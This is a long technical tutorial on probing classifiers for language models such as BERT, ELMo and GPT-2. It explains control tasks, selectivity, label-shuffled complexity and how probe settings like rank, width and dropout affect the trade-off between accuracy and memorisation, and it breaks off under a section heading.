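# Probing classifiers: how to trace and read the trade-off between accuracy and probe complexity

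## What a probing classifier measures and why its capacity matters

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small supervised model that researchers train on the internal vectors of a larger neural network to find out what those vectors contain. The larger network is usually a language model, and the probe usually predicts a property that a linguist could annotate by hand, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. When the probe does well on text it has not seen, researchers usually conclude that the network has learned information about the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method back to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies it to two newer models from the open Pythia family, following part of speech and dependency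 structure through training.

A language model converts every word of a sentence into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list at a given layer is the word's representation. In the base version of BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the probing literature, each representation has 768 numbers. ELMo, a slightly older model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a different architecture but also computes each word's representation from the whole sentence.

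To train a probe, a researcher starts from a treebank, a collection of sentences in which linguists have marked the grammar of every word. The researcher runs each sentence through the language model, saves the vector for each word next to its label, and fits a classifier to the pairs. The language model's weights stay frozen because training them would write the property into the vectors, and the result would no longer reflect what the vectors contained before. The score is the probe's accuracy on sentences the researcher kept out of training.

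In Belinkov's notation, a model $f$ turns an input $x$ into a representation $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, and a probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$. Researchers want to draw conclusions about $f$ from the probe's score, but the score depends on both $f$ and $g$, and on the data used for each.

### Three tasks

In part-of-speech labelling, the probe receives the vector of one word and predicts its part of speech. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) gives the example "love is blind", in which *love* is a noun. Since *love* is often a verb, the probe can label it with certainty only if the vector contains some information about the surrounding words.

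Dependency grammar describes a sentence as a set of arcs, each linking a word to its head, the word it depends on. In dependency-arc labelling, the probe receives the vectors of two words already known to be linked and predicts the relation between them. In "greed can blind love", the correct label for *love* and its head *blind* is direct object.

Dependency parsing is the harder version because the probe isn't given the pairs of linked words and has to pick the head of each word in the sentence. In "the old dog slept", *the* and *old* both depend on *dog*, *dog* depends on *slept*, and *slept* is the root of the sentence. Accuracy here is the share of words for which the probe picks the right head.

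*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra et al., 2020) treats the first two tasks as toy versions of part-of-speech tagging and parsing, which model whole sentences. The probe is deliberately limited to one or two vectors, so any information it uses from the rest of the sentence must already be in them.

### Vectors to compare against

We can judge whether a probe's score of 87.8 is high or low only by comparing it with what the same kind of probe scores on other vectors. Choosing those vectors requires distinguishing word types from word tokens. A word type is a distinct word form, and a token is one occurrence of it, so the two sentences about love above contain two tokens of the type *love*. BERT and ELMo produce a different vector for each token, and such representations are called contextual. A non-contextual representation has a single vector per type, so no probe, however powerful, can use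 it to tell the noun *love* from the verb *love* in part-of-speech labelling. A probe's score on non-contextual vectors therefore measures how well it can predict the labels from word identity alone.

The non-contextual baselines differ in how much information they carry beyond the word's identity. FastText learns its vectors from large amounts of text, so words with similar uses or spellings end up close together. Random vectors are drawn once per word type and encode only the word's identity. A standard one-hot vector has a 1 in the position reserved for the word and zeros everywhere else. *Pareto Probing* uses the term more loosely, for vectors that are initialized randomly and then trained together with the probe's weights.

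Another baseline uses a model with the same architecture as the language model but random weights. Its vectors still vary with the sentence.

| Vectors | Vary with the sentence | Learned from text before probing | Change while the probe trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ELMo | yes | yes | no |
| Untrained network | yes | no | no |
| fastText | no | yes | no |
| Random | no | no | no |
| One-hot (as in *Pareto Probing*) | no | no | yes |

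Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed several LSTMs, the recurrent networks in common use before transformers, including one with random weights. When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, its part-of-speech accuracy on the random network was within 3 percentage points of its accuracy on the best trained model. With 1% of the labelled sentences, accuracy on the random network fell below that of giving each word its most frequent tag, while accuracy on the best trained model dropped only 2 points. They argued that a probe with plenty of data can recover the neighbouring words from a word's vector and memorise which word combinations go with which tags. To check this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word, and these probes were more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one.

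So a probe with enough training examples can reach high accuracy on a linguistic task even if the network has learned nothing about language. This is why researchers still use random-weight baselines. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026), for example, uses a large language model with random weights as the practical floor for its probing results.

### Linear probes and probes with a hidden layer

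The simplest probe in common use is linear:

$$p(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the representation and $t$ is a label. The matrix $W$ has one row per label and one column per entry of $h$. The score for each label is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, with weights from that label's row, plus a shift from the vector $b$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the correct labels in the training data as probable as possible. For arc labelling, $h$ is the two word vectors joined end to end, so $W$ has twice as many columns.

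A probe with one hidden layer inserts an intermediate step:

$$p(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

The function $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the formula leaves out the shift terms. Applying $g$ lets the probe respond to combinations of entries that no single weighted sum picks out. Without it, the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix and the probe would be linear. This probe and deeper ones, which repeat the step, are called multilayer perceptrons.

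With BERT's 768 dimensions and the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, the standard annotated corpus of English news text, a linear probe has about 35,000 weights, and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has about 813,000. Interpretation depends on a probe's capacity, the range of input-to-label mappings it can fit. Pimentel and colleagues cite a classical result that even one hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded region if it has enough units, so the number of layers is a poor guide to capacity.

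### Two ways to get a misleading answer

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask whether an accurate probe has revealed linguistic structure in the representation or has just learned the task. Their experiment on ELMo shows why accuracy on the real task cannot answer this. A linear probe reached 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging, and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3%. They then gave every word type a random tag and trained the same probes to predict those tags. The linear probe reached 71.2% and the larger one 92.8%. Because the random tags have no linguistic content, these accuracies reflect the probes' ability to identify a word and remember an arbitrary label for it. The larger probe was much better at this, even though the two were almost equally accurate on the real task.

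Testing on held-out text catches the crudest form of memorisation but does not remove the difficulty. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), many probes with 1,024 hidden units fitted their training examples and then failed on new ones. But words recur across sentences, so a probe that has memorised a tag for *house* in training will usually get *house* right in the test sentences too. The 92.8% above is a held-out score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, repeats the warning for current models.

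Suppose a researcher always picks the most accurate probe available. Hewitt and Liang observe that if a representation is lossless, meaning that the original sentence could in principle be reconstructed from it, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Contextual vectors are probably close to lossless. Pimentel and colleagues note that two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same vector, so each vector identifies its sentence. With an expressive enough probe and unlimited data, the researcher is building a part-of-speech tagger that takes BERT vectors as input, and its accuracy reflects properties of English and of the tagger. Real probes have limited data and do not reach that point, but choosing them for accuracy alone moves toward it.

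Picking the simplest probe fails in the opposite way. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues trained linear probes with a penalty on the size of $W$. Under a severe penalty, the one-hot encoding was the best representation in all five of their languages. A researcher who trusted only very simple probes would have to conclude that one-hot vectors contain more grammar than BERT, a conclusion they call nonsensical. For most words in running text, knowing the word is nearly enough to know its part of speech, and a severely limited probe cannot exploit much else, so vectors that only identify the word are ideal for it.

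The set-up probably also contributed to the one-hot result. The penalty applied only to $W$, and the one-hot vectors could change during training. Doubling every vector and halving $W$ halves the penalty without changing the predictions, but BERT's vectors were frozen and could not be rescaled this way. The size of the one-hot advantage is therefore hard to interpret, though the argument about word identity does not depend on it.

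### Why linear probes did not settle the matter

Researchers might hope to avoid both problems by agreeing to use linear probes. Alain and Bengio (2016) made the early case for them in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. They probed each layer of image classifiers for the same classes the network was being trained to recognise. The last layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the features just before it towards linear separability, where flat boundaries divide the classes. A linear probe at an earlier layer shows how far the features have moved towards that state. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probe's error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

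Alain and Bengio also had a practical reason for using linear probes. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Probes with several layers lack this guarantee, and Alain and Bengio thought it "premature" to use them.

The argument is good for the case they studied, but it transfers badly to linguistic properties. A language model's final layer separates candidate words, but the training objective does not require nouns and verbs to be linearly separable at, say, layer six. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, objected on these grounds that most intermediate representations are not built for linear extraction, and that a linear probe's failure is not evidence that the property is missing. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the same distinction between how much information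 a representation contains and how easily a predictor can extract it.

A linear probe can also have high capacity. The linear probe on ELMo got 71.2% on random tags, which takes a lot of memorisation. Some layers of Alain and Bengio's image networks had hundreds of thousands of features, and they gave the probe a random thousand of them, partly to keep it from overfitting. The same problem arises with current language models. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the vectors often have about as many dimensions as there are labelled examples, or more, and that the labelled examples are often close to linearly separable. When there are at least as many dimensions as examples, a linear classifier can fit *any* assignment of two labels to the training set, including a random one, barring coincidences in how the points lie.

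Researchers still choose linear probes for their simplicity. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, uses a single linear layer without a shift term because, it claims, no probe has less capacity to memorise. But restricting the rank of $W$, the number of independent directions in the vector that the probe can use, reduces a linear probe's capacity further. The choice between simpler and more complex linear probes can change which representation looks best.

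*Pareto Probing*, by Pimentel and colleagues, proposes training many probes of different capacity on each representation instead of looking for one correct probe. Plotting the probes' accuracy against their complexity shows which representation supports the best accuracy at each level of complexity.

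## Using shuffled labels to measure how much a probe can memorise

A direct way to measure a probe's capacity is to train it on labels unrelated to the input, which it can fit only by memorising them. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues did this with image classifiers by shuffling the labels. As Hewitt and Liang summarise the result, the networks could fit random noise and still worked as effective models. So a network that can memorise does not necessarily do so when the real labels follow a pattern. Likewise, a probe's high score on random labels shows that it could have done well on the linguistic task by memorising, but does not show that it did.

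Hewitt and Liang relate these experiments to Rademacher complexity, a quantity from learning theory. Take a family $F$ of classifiers that output $+1$ or $-1$, and a fixed set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Flip a fair coin for each input to get a random label $\sigma_i$, find the classifier in $F$ that fits these labels best, and average over many rounds of coin flips:

$$\hat{R}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

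The sum, divided by $n$, is the share of labels the classifier gets right minus the share it gets wrong. If the best classifier gets a fraction $a$ right, this is $2a - 1$. A family that can fit every labelling has complexity 1, and one whose best member gets 60% right on average has complexity 0.2. Random-label training is a rough version of the same measurement because it uses the classifier that training finds, which may not be the best one, and often only one shuffle. The inputs $x_i$ appear in the formula, so the same family of probes can have different complexity on different vectors.

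### Two ways to randomise the labels

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word type a random label and keeps it fixed. For part of speech, the procedure is:

1. For every word type in the corpus, draw one of the 45 tags at random. Hewitt and Liang draw tags in proportion to their frequency in the treebank, which gives the control task roughly the same mix of labels as the real one.
2. Relabel every token, in both the training text and the held-out text, with the tag of its type.
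3. Train a probe on the relabelled training text, with the same architecture and settings as the probe for the real task.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out text.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For the ELMo scores in the previous section, selectivity is $97.3 - 92.8 = 4.5$ for the probe with 1,000 hidden units and $97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0$ for the linear probe. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe's small gain in accuracy may come from its greater capacity. They also measured selectivity across many other probe settings.

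The label-shuffled measure in *Pareto Probing* breaks the link between label and word as well. Pimentel and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take the training tokens, each with its vector and its true label.
2. Permute the labels across tokens, so that each label occurs as often as before but on arbitrary tokens.
3. Train a probe on the permuted pairs.
4. Measure its accuracy on those same pairs. This is the probe's complexity.
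5. Train a second probe with the same architecture on the true labels and measure its accuracy on test text.

Steps 4 and 5 give the two coordinates of one point on the plot of accuracy against complexity.

The two sentences about love from the previous section show the difference. In the control task below, *love* and *blind* each keep one label in both sentences. The shuffled version reassigns the seven true labels among the tokens, and here the two tokens of each word end up with different labels.

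| Token | love | is | blind | greed | can | blind | love |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | noun | verb | adjective | noun | auxiliary | verb | noun |
| Control task | adverb | noun | verb | noun | adjective | verb | adverb |
| Label-shuffled | verb | noun | noun | auxiliary | verb | adjective | noun |

A control task detects whether a probe can identify a word from its vector and memorise a label for it, which can raise the probe's score on held-out text. It cannot detect memorisation of individual tokens that does not carry over to new sentences. Label-shuffled accuracy does detect this, because the probe has to assign different labels to two tokens of the same word. It measures how finely a probe can divide up the training vectors, but not whether that ability would help on new text.

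Both designs need adapting for dependency parsing, where the answer is a position in the sentence. Because sentences differ in length, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, a selectivity of $-0.7$. The random rules were easier for the probe to learn than the grammar. Selectivity therefore depends on how hard the linguistic task is as well as on memorisation, so figures for parsing and part of speech are not comparable. For their shuffled version of parsing, Pimentel and colleagues permuted the heads within each sentence, so the resulting arcs no longer form a tree.

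Pimentel and colleagues also propose fully shuffled accuracy. They shuffle the order of the words before running the text through the language model, and shuffle the labels too. They reason that a network may find it easier to memorise labels for structured input, such as real sentences, than for noise. If label-shuffled accuracy is much higher than fully shuffled accuracy, the probe is using the structure of real sentences to memorise labels. This test is only useful for contextual vectors, because shuffling the words does not change their fastText vectors.

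The choice between the two measures made almost no difference for part-of-speech and arc labelling. The area under BERT's frontier in English was 0.79 on both measures for part of speech, and 0.80 and 0.81 for arcs. In English dependency parsing, the probes memorised much less when the words were out of order. That gap is hard to attribute to the probes alone, because BERT learned from ordered text and scrambling the sentences may also change how well its vectors separate tokens.

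### What a look-up table would score

The highest possible score on a control task is usually below 100%, because some test words never occur in training. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues calculate this maximum with a "probe" that has no learned parameters. It memorises the label of every word type in the training text and returns the most common label for any other word.

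Let $u$ be the out-of-vocabulary rate, the share of test tokens whose type does not occur in training. Let $e$ be the error rate of always guessing the commonest label. The table is right on every token it has stored, a share of $1 - u$. On the remaining share $u$, it is right with probability $1 - e$. Its accuracy is

$$(1 - u) + u(1 - e) = 1 - ue$$

If 5% of test tokens are unseen words and the most common label covers 14% of tokens, then $u = 0.05$, $e = 0.86$, and the ceiling is $1 - 0.043 = 95.7\%$. A more powerful probe cannot be expected to exceed this, because the labels of unseen words are drawn independently at random and can't be predicted from spelling or context.

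The ceiling also sets a lower limit on selectivity. With these figures, a probe that scores 97.3% on the real task cannot have a selectivity below 1.6, even if it memorises every training word. If it memorised nothing and always guessed the most common label on the control task, its selectivity would be 83.3. In that range, a selectivity of 4.5 is very close to the bottom and 26.0 is in the lower third. Hewitt and Liang do not report the exact ceiling for their data, but it must be at least 95.5%, because one of their probes reached that score on a network with random weights.

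The same look-up table would do badly on shuffled labels, because it gives one answer per word and shuffling gives the tokens of a frequent word many different labels. For a word with thousands of tokens, the best single answer has an accuracy only slightly above the most common label's share of all tokens.

### Memorisation depends on the vectors too

This limit applies to every probe trained on non-contextual vectors, however large. All tokens of a type have the same fastText vector, so any probe must give them all the same label. Suppose a word has ten training tokens, and six of them drew the label *noun* in the shuffle. The probe can get at most six right, and its accuracy on that word cannot exceed 60%. In general, if $n_{w,t}$ is the number of tokens of word $w$ that drew label $t$, and $N$ is the total number of tokens, then

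$$\text{label-shuffled accuracy} \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w}\max_{t}\, n_{w,t}$$

A probe can perfectly fit the label of a word that occurs only once, so the ceiling rises with the share of rare words in the training text. It is higher in arc labelling, where the input is a pair of vectors, because two given words are linked less often than either one occurs. BERT has no such ceiling in principle, since practically every token has its own vector.

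The same network can therefore have a lower complexity on fastText than on BERT. This favours fastText when the two are compared at a fixed complexity. A large network on fastText may count as simple because its input prevents it from telling tokens apart, yet it can still use all of its remaining capacity on the real task.

Accuracy on a control task also depends on the representation being probed. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks as tasks that "can only be learned by the probe itself". In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reasoned that if control accuracy reflected only the probe, it should stay the same when the representation changes. They built a part-of-speech control task for GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and ran the same probes on a copy of the model with random weights. The probes' control accuracy fell sharply.

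Hewitt and Liang's results also vary with the representation. The table gives control-task accuracy in both studies. The ELMo figures are calculated as real-task accuracy minus selectivity.

| Vectors | Linear probe | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 75.7 | 95.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 71.2 | 92.8 |
| ELMo, second layer | 65.2 | 88.2 |
| GPT-2, random weights | 35.8 | 45.7 |
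| GPT-2, trained | 48.8 | 69.6 |

In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, probes memorised labels most easily from the untrained network, but in Li and colleagues' experiment, memorising was harder from the untrained network than from the trained one. Differences in set-up may explain the disagreement. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the network above them, so each word's identity was probably still easy to read. Li and colleagues reset all the parameters of a twelve-layer model. They also trained their probes for a single pass over the data, which may be too short to memorise a label for each word from noisy vectors. Whatever the cause, a control score from one representation does not reliably predict how much the same probe can memorise from another.

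Li and colleagues also tested a method they call probing via prompting, which has no separate classifier. They put a learned prefix of 200 artificial tokens before the input, and GPT-2 predicts the label as its next token. On trained GPT-2, this method scored 94.3% on part of speech and 74.5% on the control task, a selectivity of 19.8. The multilayer perceptron's selectivity was 24.4 and the linear probe's was 40.8, so prompting was the least selective of the three. But on random GPT-2, prompting scored only 13.1% on part of speech, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the other two probes reached 47.9% and 38.8%. Judging the methods by their scores on a random network would therefore suggest that prompting learns the least on its own.

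Li and colleagues favour that conclusion but concede that the prefix is trained and could learn part of the task. They suggest that the prefix works by steering GPT-2's own computation, which would be difficult in a network of random weights. If so, prompting could score low on the random model and still have a large capacity to memorise, as its score of 74.5% on the trained model's control task suggests.

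Hewitt and Liang find it useful that selectivity depends on the representation. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier studies had also found the first layer better for part of speech. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it to predict the tag. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may therefore not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

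Hewitt and Liang compare ELMo with the untrained network in the same way. A linear probe scored 96.3% on the untrained network, almost the same as on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity on the untrained network was only 20.6. They conclude that probes on the second layer rely much less on word identity, and so must be using something that ELMo learned. Accuracy alone might have suggested that the second layer had learned nothing about part of speech.

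### The floor and the stopping rule

Even a probe with no capacity to memorise can ignore its input and always predict the most common label, so the floor on shuffled labels is that label's share of the tokens. In Li and colleagues' control task, picking one of the 48 tags at random would be right 2.1% of the time, but the most common tag covered 6.6% of tokens. This is probably because a few words such as *the* make up a large part of any English text, so the tags randomly assigned to them become common. The floor can therefore change from one random assignment to the next, which is a reason to average over several.

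On unbalanced tasks, a probe can score well on shuffled labels without memorising anything. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, the probe predicts whether two expressions refer to the same thing, and the more common answer is right 78.3% of the time. With these labels shuffled, a probe that had memorised nothing would score about 78%, leaving only 22 points to separate weak probes from strong ones. An accuracy of 80% on shuffled labels would therefore mean very little memorisation on this task but a great deal in part-of-speech labelling.

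The stopping rule can distort the measurement more severely. Researchers usually stop training a probe when its loss on a validation set stops improving. Hewitt and Liang halved the learning rate after each pass over the data that failed to bring this loss to a new minimum, and stopped after four such passes in a row. This works for a control task because words keep their labels in the validation text, so the validation loss continues to fall as the probe memorises more words.

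When labels are shuffled across tokens, nothing the probe memorises helps it on the validation set. Its lowest expected validation loss comes from ignoring the input and giving each label a probability equal to its overall frequency. A probe learns these frequencies early in training. As it begins to fit individual tokens, it assigns high probability to wrong labels on the validation set, and its loss there rises. The stopping rule then ends training before the probe has memorised much. Large and small probes would both finish with memorisation scores near the minimum, so the horizontal axis would show almost no difference in their capacity.

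A shuffled run should instead continue until accuracy on the shuffled training set levels off, or for a fixed number of steps large enough for the biggest probe. *Pareto Probing* does not state which stopping rule its shuffled runs used, so anyone reproducing its complexity values needs to check the released code. New studies should report their stopping rule, because two laboratories could train the same probes on the same vectors and report different complexities if one stopped earlier.

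Scoring a shuffled-label probe on held-out data is still useful as a check for errors. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) uses linear probes to test whether a language model has already seen the questions in a benchmark. His protocol includes rerunning the whole analysis with random labels in place of the real ones. The probe should do no better than chance on held-out items. If it does better, information has usually leaked between the training and test data.

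Braun also retrains the probe on many permutations of the labels to see how high a score can arise by chance. In simulations with no real effect, this procedure gave a false positive in 2.0 to 2.5% of runs. An alternative that kept the fitted probe fixed and resampled the test items gave false positives in up to 8.7% of runs, above the intended limit of 5%. Retraining matters because fitting the probe contributes to the variation in its score.

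### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks remove ambiguity by giving every word type a single label. In a control task, *love* is always a noun or always a verb. Because the labels are also random, the task is easy and does not resemble language, and its best solution is the look-up table described above.

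Pimentel and colleagues' second objection is to treating memorisation as a fault. People who know a language have memorised many words, but a researcher who chooses probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising.

Pimentel and colleagues also dispute Hewitt and Liang's examples of selective probes being more trustworthy. In one example, the larger probe often labelled *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the treebank has a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe used two clues, the plural ending and the word's status as a name, to draw a distinction that ELMo itself might not draw. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe was more accurate overall, so researchers who rely on it will be misled less often.

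The best reply to the first objection is that a control task does not need to resemble language. It measures how well a probe can memorise a label for each word, and it does this well because a look-up table can solve the task and knowledge of grammar does not help. But because the task lacks ambiguity, it does not test whether a probe could also memorise which tag a word takes next to certain neighbours, as Zhang and Bowman suspected of their own probes.

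The second objection doesn't account for the probe's own memorisation. Knowing that *house* is usually a noun is part of knowing English, but a probe can learn this from the labels in the treebank, and would learn it just as well from random vectors that only identify the word. The probe's success is then no evidence that the language model learned it. Researchers who want to find out what the model learned therefore have good reason to measure how much the probe could have learned on its own.

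The objection is stronger against selectivity as a rule for choosing probes. Subtracting control accuracy penalises a probe for reading word identity from the vectors, even though word identity is real information that the language model may use. Hewitt and Liang wanted probes to be accurate as well as selective, and accepted that a multilayer perceptron might be the better choice for dependency parsing, where it found structure that their simplest probe missed. But selectivity is a single number, so it cannot show how much accuracy a researcher loses for a given reduction in memorisation. In *Pareto Probing*, written with Saphra later in 2020, Pimentel, Williams and Cotterell kept the measurement of memorisation but plotted it on its own axis.

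### Test words that never occur in training

Some researchers avoid the problem by keeping the words in the training and test sets separate. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) trained probes to predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word, using vectors from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Each word appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets. The probes scored above 80% at most layers when they read the vector at the end of the word. The study argues that this design makes control tasks unnecessary, because memorising the counts for the training words would not help a probe with the test words.

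If every test word is new, then $u = 1$ in the look-up formula, and the ceiling of a control task falls to $1 - e$, the share of the most common label. Every probe should then score about the same, so the control task could not distinguish between them.

The study goes too far in presenting this as a remedy that Hewitt and Liang accept. Their paper mentions "careful task design" as one way earlier work had put accuracies in context, but immediately adds the point about expressive probes and lossless representations. Separating the words prevents the probe from reusing whole words, but the probe can still learn to count letters from the training labels.

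A probe can also memorise parts of words. Language models split many words into shorter pieces, and the same piece can occur in a training word and a test word. A probe could learn how many times *t* occurs in each common piece and add up the counts for a word it has never seen. According to the study, the combination of pieces is still new, but a probe that adds up counts does not need to have seen the combination. The study's test on individual pieces is less vulnerable to this problem because no piece appears in both training and test. Probes in that test scored above 90% in the early layers of a Qwen model, so reuse of identical pieces cannot explain the whole result. Related pieces, such as the singular and plural of a noun, may still have similar vectors and similar counts. Running the same probes on a model with random weights would help to show how much this matters.

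If the training and test sets shared no words, even *the* and *of* would each appear in only one set, and a part-of-speech test would measure how well a probe labels unfamiliar words, which is a small part of tagging ordinary text. Separating the words also doesn't measure complexity, so a study that does this still needs label-shuffled accuracy, or some other measure of capacity, to place its probes on a frontier of accuracy against complexity.

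## Choosing the probes to train: layers, width, dropout, rank and norm

Drawing a frontier requires training probes that range from very limited to very powerful. Some settings limit what a probe can represent, whatever values its weights take, while others only influence which weights result from training. Pimentel and colleagues call the first a matter of capacity and the second a bias, and they want anyone who introduces a complexity measure to make clear which of the two it captures.

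| Setting | What it changes | Limits what the probe can represent? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hidden layers | How many times the probe recombines the entries of the vector | Yes |
| Hidden size | How many numbers a hidden layer passes on | Yes |
| Matrix rank | How many directions in the vector a linear probe can use | Yes |
| Dropout | Which entries the probe can see at each training step | No |
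| Weight decay | How much large weights cost during training | No |
| Nuclear-norm penalty | How much a large weight matrix costs, measured by its singular values | No |
| Early stopping | How many steps training lasts | No |
| Training-set size | How many labelled sentences the probe learns from | No |

A penalty can fail to prevent memorisation because training may still reach weights that let the probe memorise, whereas no such weights exist for a probe with too few hidden units.

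### Counting weights

For part-of-speech labelling, Pimentel and colleagues used treebanks from Universal Dependencies, a multilingual collection with a shared set of 17 tags. With 768-dimensional vectors and no bias terms, a linear probe has $17 \times 768$ weights. To limit the probe's rank to $r$, a researcher replaces its weight matrix $W$ with the product of a $17 \times r$ matrix and an $r \times 768$ matrix. A probe with one hidden layer of $r$ units has matrices of the same sizes, so both probes have $r(768 + 17)$ weights.

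| Probe | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Linear, rank at most 10 | 7,850 |
| Linear, no rank limit | 13,056 |
| One hidden layer of 32 units | 25,120 |
| One hidden layer of 1,024 units | 803,840 |

A rank-10 linear probe and a probe with 10 hidden units both reduce the vector to 10 numbers before scoring the tags. The only difference is that the hidden layer replaces negative numbers with zero. Experiments on ELMo show that this step adds a lot of capacity, even though it adds no weights.

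### Hewitt and Liang's experiments with ELMo

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang tested most of these settings on the first layer of ELMo. They trained their default probes, which had 1,000 hidden units, no dropout and no weight decay, on 39,832 sentences of the Penn Treebank. They then varied each setting separately and recorded accuracy and selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

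They used two tasks, part-of-speech labelling and dependency parsing without the root of the sentence, which they call dependency edge prediction. For parsing, the counterpart of the linear probe is a bilinear one. It scores word $j$ as the head of word $i$ by

$$\mathrm{score}(i, j) = h_j^\top A\, h_i$$

and picks the word with the highest score. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries, so $A$ has about a million weights, which is a lot for a probe that researchers usually count as simple. The multilayer perceptrons join the two vectors end to end and compute a score from the result.

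The table gives results for the default settings, for dropout of 0.4, and for settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand to combine accuracy with selectivity. The top row in each group is a linear probe for part of speech and a bilinear probe for parsing.

| Settings | Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Selectivity | Parsing accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 6.6 |
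| | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 4.5 | 92.3 | −0.7 |
| | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 1.9 |
| Dropout 0.4 | Linear or bilinear | 97.1 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 16.7 |
| | One hidden layer | 97.5 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 0.7 |
| | Two hidden layers | 97.4 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 1.3 |
| Hand-picked | Linear or bilinear | 97.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 7.9 |
| | One hidden layer | 97.2 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 6.2 |
| | Two hidden layers | 97.2 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 3.0 |

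#### Width and rank

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang tried ranks and hidden sizes of 2, 4, 10 and 45. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. They concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units are far larger than the task requires. For parsing, they found that about 50 units were enough.

The number of weights also predicts memorisation poorly among the hand-picked part-of-speech probes. The probe with a hidden layer scored 80.6% on the control task. The paper gives it 10 hidden units in the caption of its results table but 45 in the main text. With 10 units, it would have exactly as many weights as the rank-10 linear probe, which scored 64.0%. With 45, it would have about 48,000 weights, close to the 46,000 of a linear probe without a rank limit, which scored 71.2%. In either case, it memorised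 much more than a linear probe of about the same size.

#### Dropout

Dropout sets a random share of the entries to zero at each training step, so that the probe cannot rely on any single entry. After training, the probe uses all of them. Hewitt and Liang describe dropout as the most popular way to regularise probes, but it did little to stop their multilayer perceptrons from memorising. With dropout of 0.4, the selectivity of the part-of-speech probe with one hidden layer fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Other rates between 0.2 and 0.8 did not consistently help either.

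This is probably because many entries of an ELMo vector carry information about the word's identity, so a probe given only some of them can still identify a common word and output its random tag. Labels shuffled across tokens are harder to fit, because the probe has to distinguish occurrences of the same word by small differences in their vectors, which dropout may hide. So the result does not rule out dropout as a way to vary label-shuffled accuracy, the share of shuffled training labels that a probe can fit.

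Dropout was more effective on the simpler probes. It reduced the bilinear probe's control accuracy from 82.4% to 73.7% while its parsing accuracy rose, giving that probe the highest selectivity of any parsing probe in the table.

The paper's discussion misreports this result, giving 16.7 as the selectivity of the bilinear probe without regularisation. In the results table, 16.7 is the selectivity of the bilinear probe with dropout, and the default probe, which has no regularisation, has 6.6. The table is almost certainly right, because another experiment in the paper, also with default settings, gives 6.7. At default settings, replacing the bilinear probe with a multilayer perceptron of one hidden layer therefore gains 3.3 points of accuracy and loses 7.3 points of selectivity, rather than the 17.4 points that the discussion's figures would give.

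The correction also undermines Hewitt and Liang's conclusion that their hand-picked settings were considerably more selective than dropout in all cases. For the bilinear probe, the hand-picked setting had a selectivity of 7.9, less than half of dropout's, and was only 0.6 points more accurate.

#### Weight decay, training data and early stopping

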